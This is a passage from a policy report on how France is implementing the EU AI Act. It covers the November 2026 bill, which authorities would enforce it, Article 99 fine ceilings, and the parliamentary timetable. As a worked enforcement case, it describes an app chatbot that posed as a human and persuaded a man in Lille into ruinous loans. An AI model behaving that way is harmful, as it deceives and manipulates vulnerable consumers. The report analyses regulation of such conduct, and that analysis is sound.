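The Senate committee accepted the scheme in principle and complained mainly that the government had not written it into the bill.

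### The bill of November 2026

The government's second attempt is the 52-article bill that went to the Council of Ministers on 25 November 2026. It also covers the AI Act, which suggests that the government no longer relies on the older bill for this.

The official file on Vie publique lists the bill, an explanatory memorandum, an impact assessment and the Conseil d'État's opinion. The government chose to publish that opinion, according to the notice for the Conseil d'État's *Avis sur un projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d'adaptation*. Neither the file page nor the notice summarises the AI articles, so the best way to judge them is against what a French statute has to settle.

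**Who is responsible.** The statute could list every use of AI and the authority that oversees it, as the chart does, or set out the main division of responsibilities and leave the details to a government decree. A decree would be easier to update when the EU changes the Act, as it did in 2026. However, because CNIL and Arcom are independent of the government, Parliament would have good reason to define their new duties itself.

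The simplest way to set investigators' powers would be to extend each body's existing powers to the AI Act. That would work well for the DGCCRF, which already inspects businesses and tests products, but less well for Arcom, whose usual work does not involve taking products apart.

The legislation must also settle who imposes fines, since the AI Act lets states give this task to courts or to other bodies. CNIL has a separate sanctions committee, whose members do not run the investigations, while the DGCCRF can impose some fines itself and sends other cases to prosecutors. If the legislation kept these procedures, the maker of a manipulative app could face different proceedings depending on which authority took the case.

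Article 99 of the AI Act lets each country decide whether the state can be fined. This matters in France because CNIL would supervise AI used by the police, and under French data protection law CNIL cannot fine the state. If the new law followed the same rule, CNIL could order a police force to stop using a banned system but could not fine the force.

To avoid double punishment, Parliament could require authorities to notify each other before they open a case, and let only one of them impose a fine. That would answer the Conseil d'État's 2025 objection and help decide who takes the lead, which the chart leaves open on 13 lines.

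### The penalty ceilings in Article 99

Article 99 sets maximum fines, which French law will have to respect. For most companies, the limit is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is the lower of the two. The table applies these limits to a start-up with a turnover of €4 million and a group with a turnover of €2 billion.

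| Breach | Ceiling | Start-up | Large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | €35 million or 7% | €280,000 | €140 million |
| Transparency obligations and most high-risk duties | €15 million or 3% | €120,000 | €60 million |
| Incorrect or misleading information given to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | €40,000 | €20 million |

These are maximums. The authority must consider, among other things, how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether it was intentional. States may also provide for warnings and other non-monetary measures.

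Renaissance Numérique (2026) recommends a deterrent approach inspired by this scale, whose top rate is 7%. That rate would certainly deter a large corporate group, but a good share of the French cases would probably involve smaller companies with much lower maximum fines, because many of the largest developers answer to the AI Office for their chatbots.

Small companies already face larger fines under the GDPR, which allows up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is *higher*, for serious breaches and has no lower ceiling for small firms. In theory, CNIL could fine the €4 million start-up far more for misusing personal data than any authority could for a banned AI practice. A fine near €20 million would be disproportionate for a company that size, but the comparison shows that the French authorities need the power to enforce the AI Act's own rules more than they need bigger fines.

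### What the authorities can do in December 2026

Suppose the man in Lille complains this month about the app that persuaded him to take out ruinous loans. The app's maker has probably broken Article 50, because the chatbot posed as a human, and may also have broken Article 5.

The DGCCRF has the best case. An EU directive already bans misleading and aggressive commercial practices. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, describes it as a "general safety net". The directive covers all kinds of traders that target consumers in the EU, including those based elsewhere, and protects vulnerable consumers.

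The DGCCRF could order the company to stop passing its chatbot off as a human. It could also send the case to a prosecutor, since misleading practices are a criminal offence in France, with fines of up to 10% of average annual turnover.

However, the DGCCRF would have to show that the deception was likely to affect what consumers decided to buy or sign, which Article 50 does not require. If the chatbot had posed as a human but given sensible advice, the consumer-law case would be much weaker, but the breach of the AI Act would be just as clear.

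**CNIL** could examine how the app used the man's bank data. It could inspect the company, and could order it to stop and fine it if the company had no legal basis for profiling his debts or had not told him about the profiling. CNIL would have much weaker grounds to act if he had typed in his debts himself and the company had handled them as promised, even though the loans would be just as ruinous.

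**Arcom** could do very little. Its powers under the Digital Services Act cover online intermediaries such as social networks, not an app that only sells its own service. If the maker had advertised on a platform based in France, Arcom could check whether the platform had labelled the advertisements properly, but that check would not cover the chatbot.

Arcom therefore depends on the bill more than the other two do. The chart lists Arcom and the DGCCRF as equals on manipulative AI, but only the DGCCRF has powers it could use in that area today.

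None of them can yet order the company to take the app off the market for breaking Article 5, or fine the company under Article 99. The man could sue the company himself and argue that breaking the AI Act was a fault that cost him money. He would have to pay a lawyer and prove his loss, which is hard for someone already in debt.

The gap is different for nudification apps, which Article 5 has banned since 2 December 2026. Consumer law is poorly suited to them because the victim is usually not the customer. Under French criminal law, anyone who *shares* a sexual deepfake without the consent of the person depicted faces up to two years in prison, or three if they put it online. The new ban applies to the company that supplies the app, even if the company never publishes a picture.

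CNIL would probably be best placed to act against such a company, since the app processes photographs of people without their consent. Italy's data protection authority set a precedent in October 2025, when it used the GDPR to stop the maker of the Clothoff app from processing Italian users' data.

Passing the bill later may not fill the gap for cases like these, because the French constitution bars punishing anyone under a law that did not exist when they acted. If the budgeting app's maker fixed its chatbot in January and the bill passed in June, a fine under the new law would be hard to defend. The maker would face a fine if it left the chatbot unfixed after the bill passed.

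### France's notification to the Commission

France should have notified the Commission of its authorities by August 2025. In February 2026, the Senate committee's report still described the country as late, and in April the Commission's list of contact points had no French entry. Parliament has passed neither bill, so it cannot have designated the authorities by statute since then.

The Commission can pressure a late state through an infringement procedure. It sends a formal notice, then a reasoned opinion, and finally takes the state to the EU's Court of Justice. The court can impose financial penalties at the first judgment if a state has failed to report how it transposed a directive. But the AI Act is a regulation, so France would normally risk a penalty only if it lost in court and then ignored the judgment, which would take years.

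Under the Digital Services Act, member states had to name their coordinators by February 2024. In May 2025 the Commission decided to take five states to court, four of which had named a coordinator but had not given it the powers it needed. France would be in much the same position if it sent the Commission the names on its chart without passing a law.

### The parliamentary timetable

Unless the government uses the accelerated procedure, the constitution requires six weeks between the filing of a bill and its first debate in the full chamber. The second chamber must wait four weeks after receiving the text before debating it. On that timetable, the new bill could not reach its first full debate before January 2027.

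The accelerated procedure removes those waiting periods, but it does not guarantee quick passage. The government used it for the 2025 bill, which still took about three months to reach the floor of the Senate and had not become law after a year.

actuEL Direction juridique called the new bill's future uncertain in its headline, and the calendar alone would justify that. France elects a president in April 2027, and Parliament usually stops sitting around the end of February before such an election. If the new bill moved at the pace of the old one, senators or deputies would be starting their first debate just as the session closed.

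The risk is greater because no party or alliance has had a majority in the National Assembly since the 2024 election, and the government has to find votes for each bill. The next president could also dissolve the Assembly, and bills pending there would lapse.

Because the AI provisions are part of an omnibus bill, a dispute over an unrelated subject can hold up the AI authorities, even if nobody objects to them. The 2025 bill also covered gas networks and the environmental policing of livestock farms, and the new one also covers foreign investment and environmental crime. A separate AI bill would avoid this problem, but it would need its own place in a crowded parliamentary calendar.

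If the bill does not pass before the election, the next government could still take it up in the second half of 2027. The high-risk duties for recruitment, credit scoring and the other Annex III uses begin that December.
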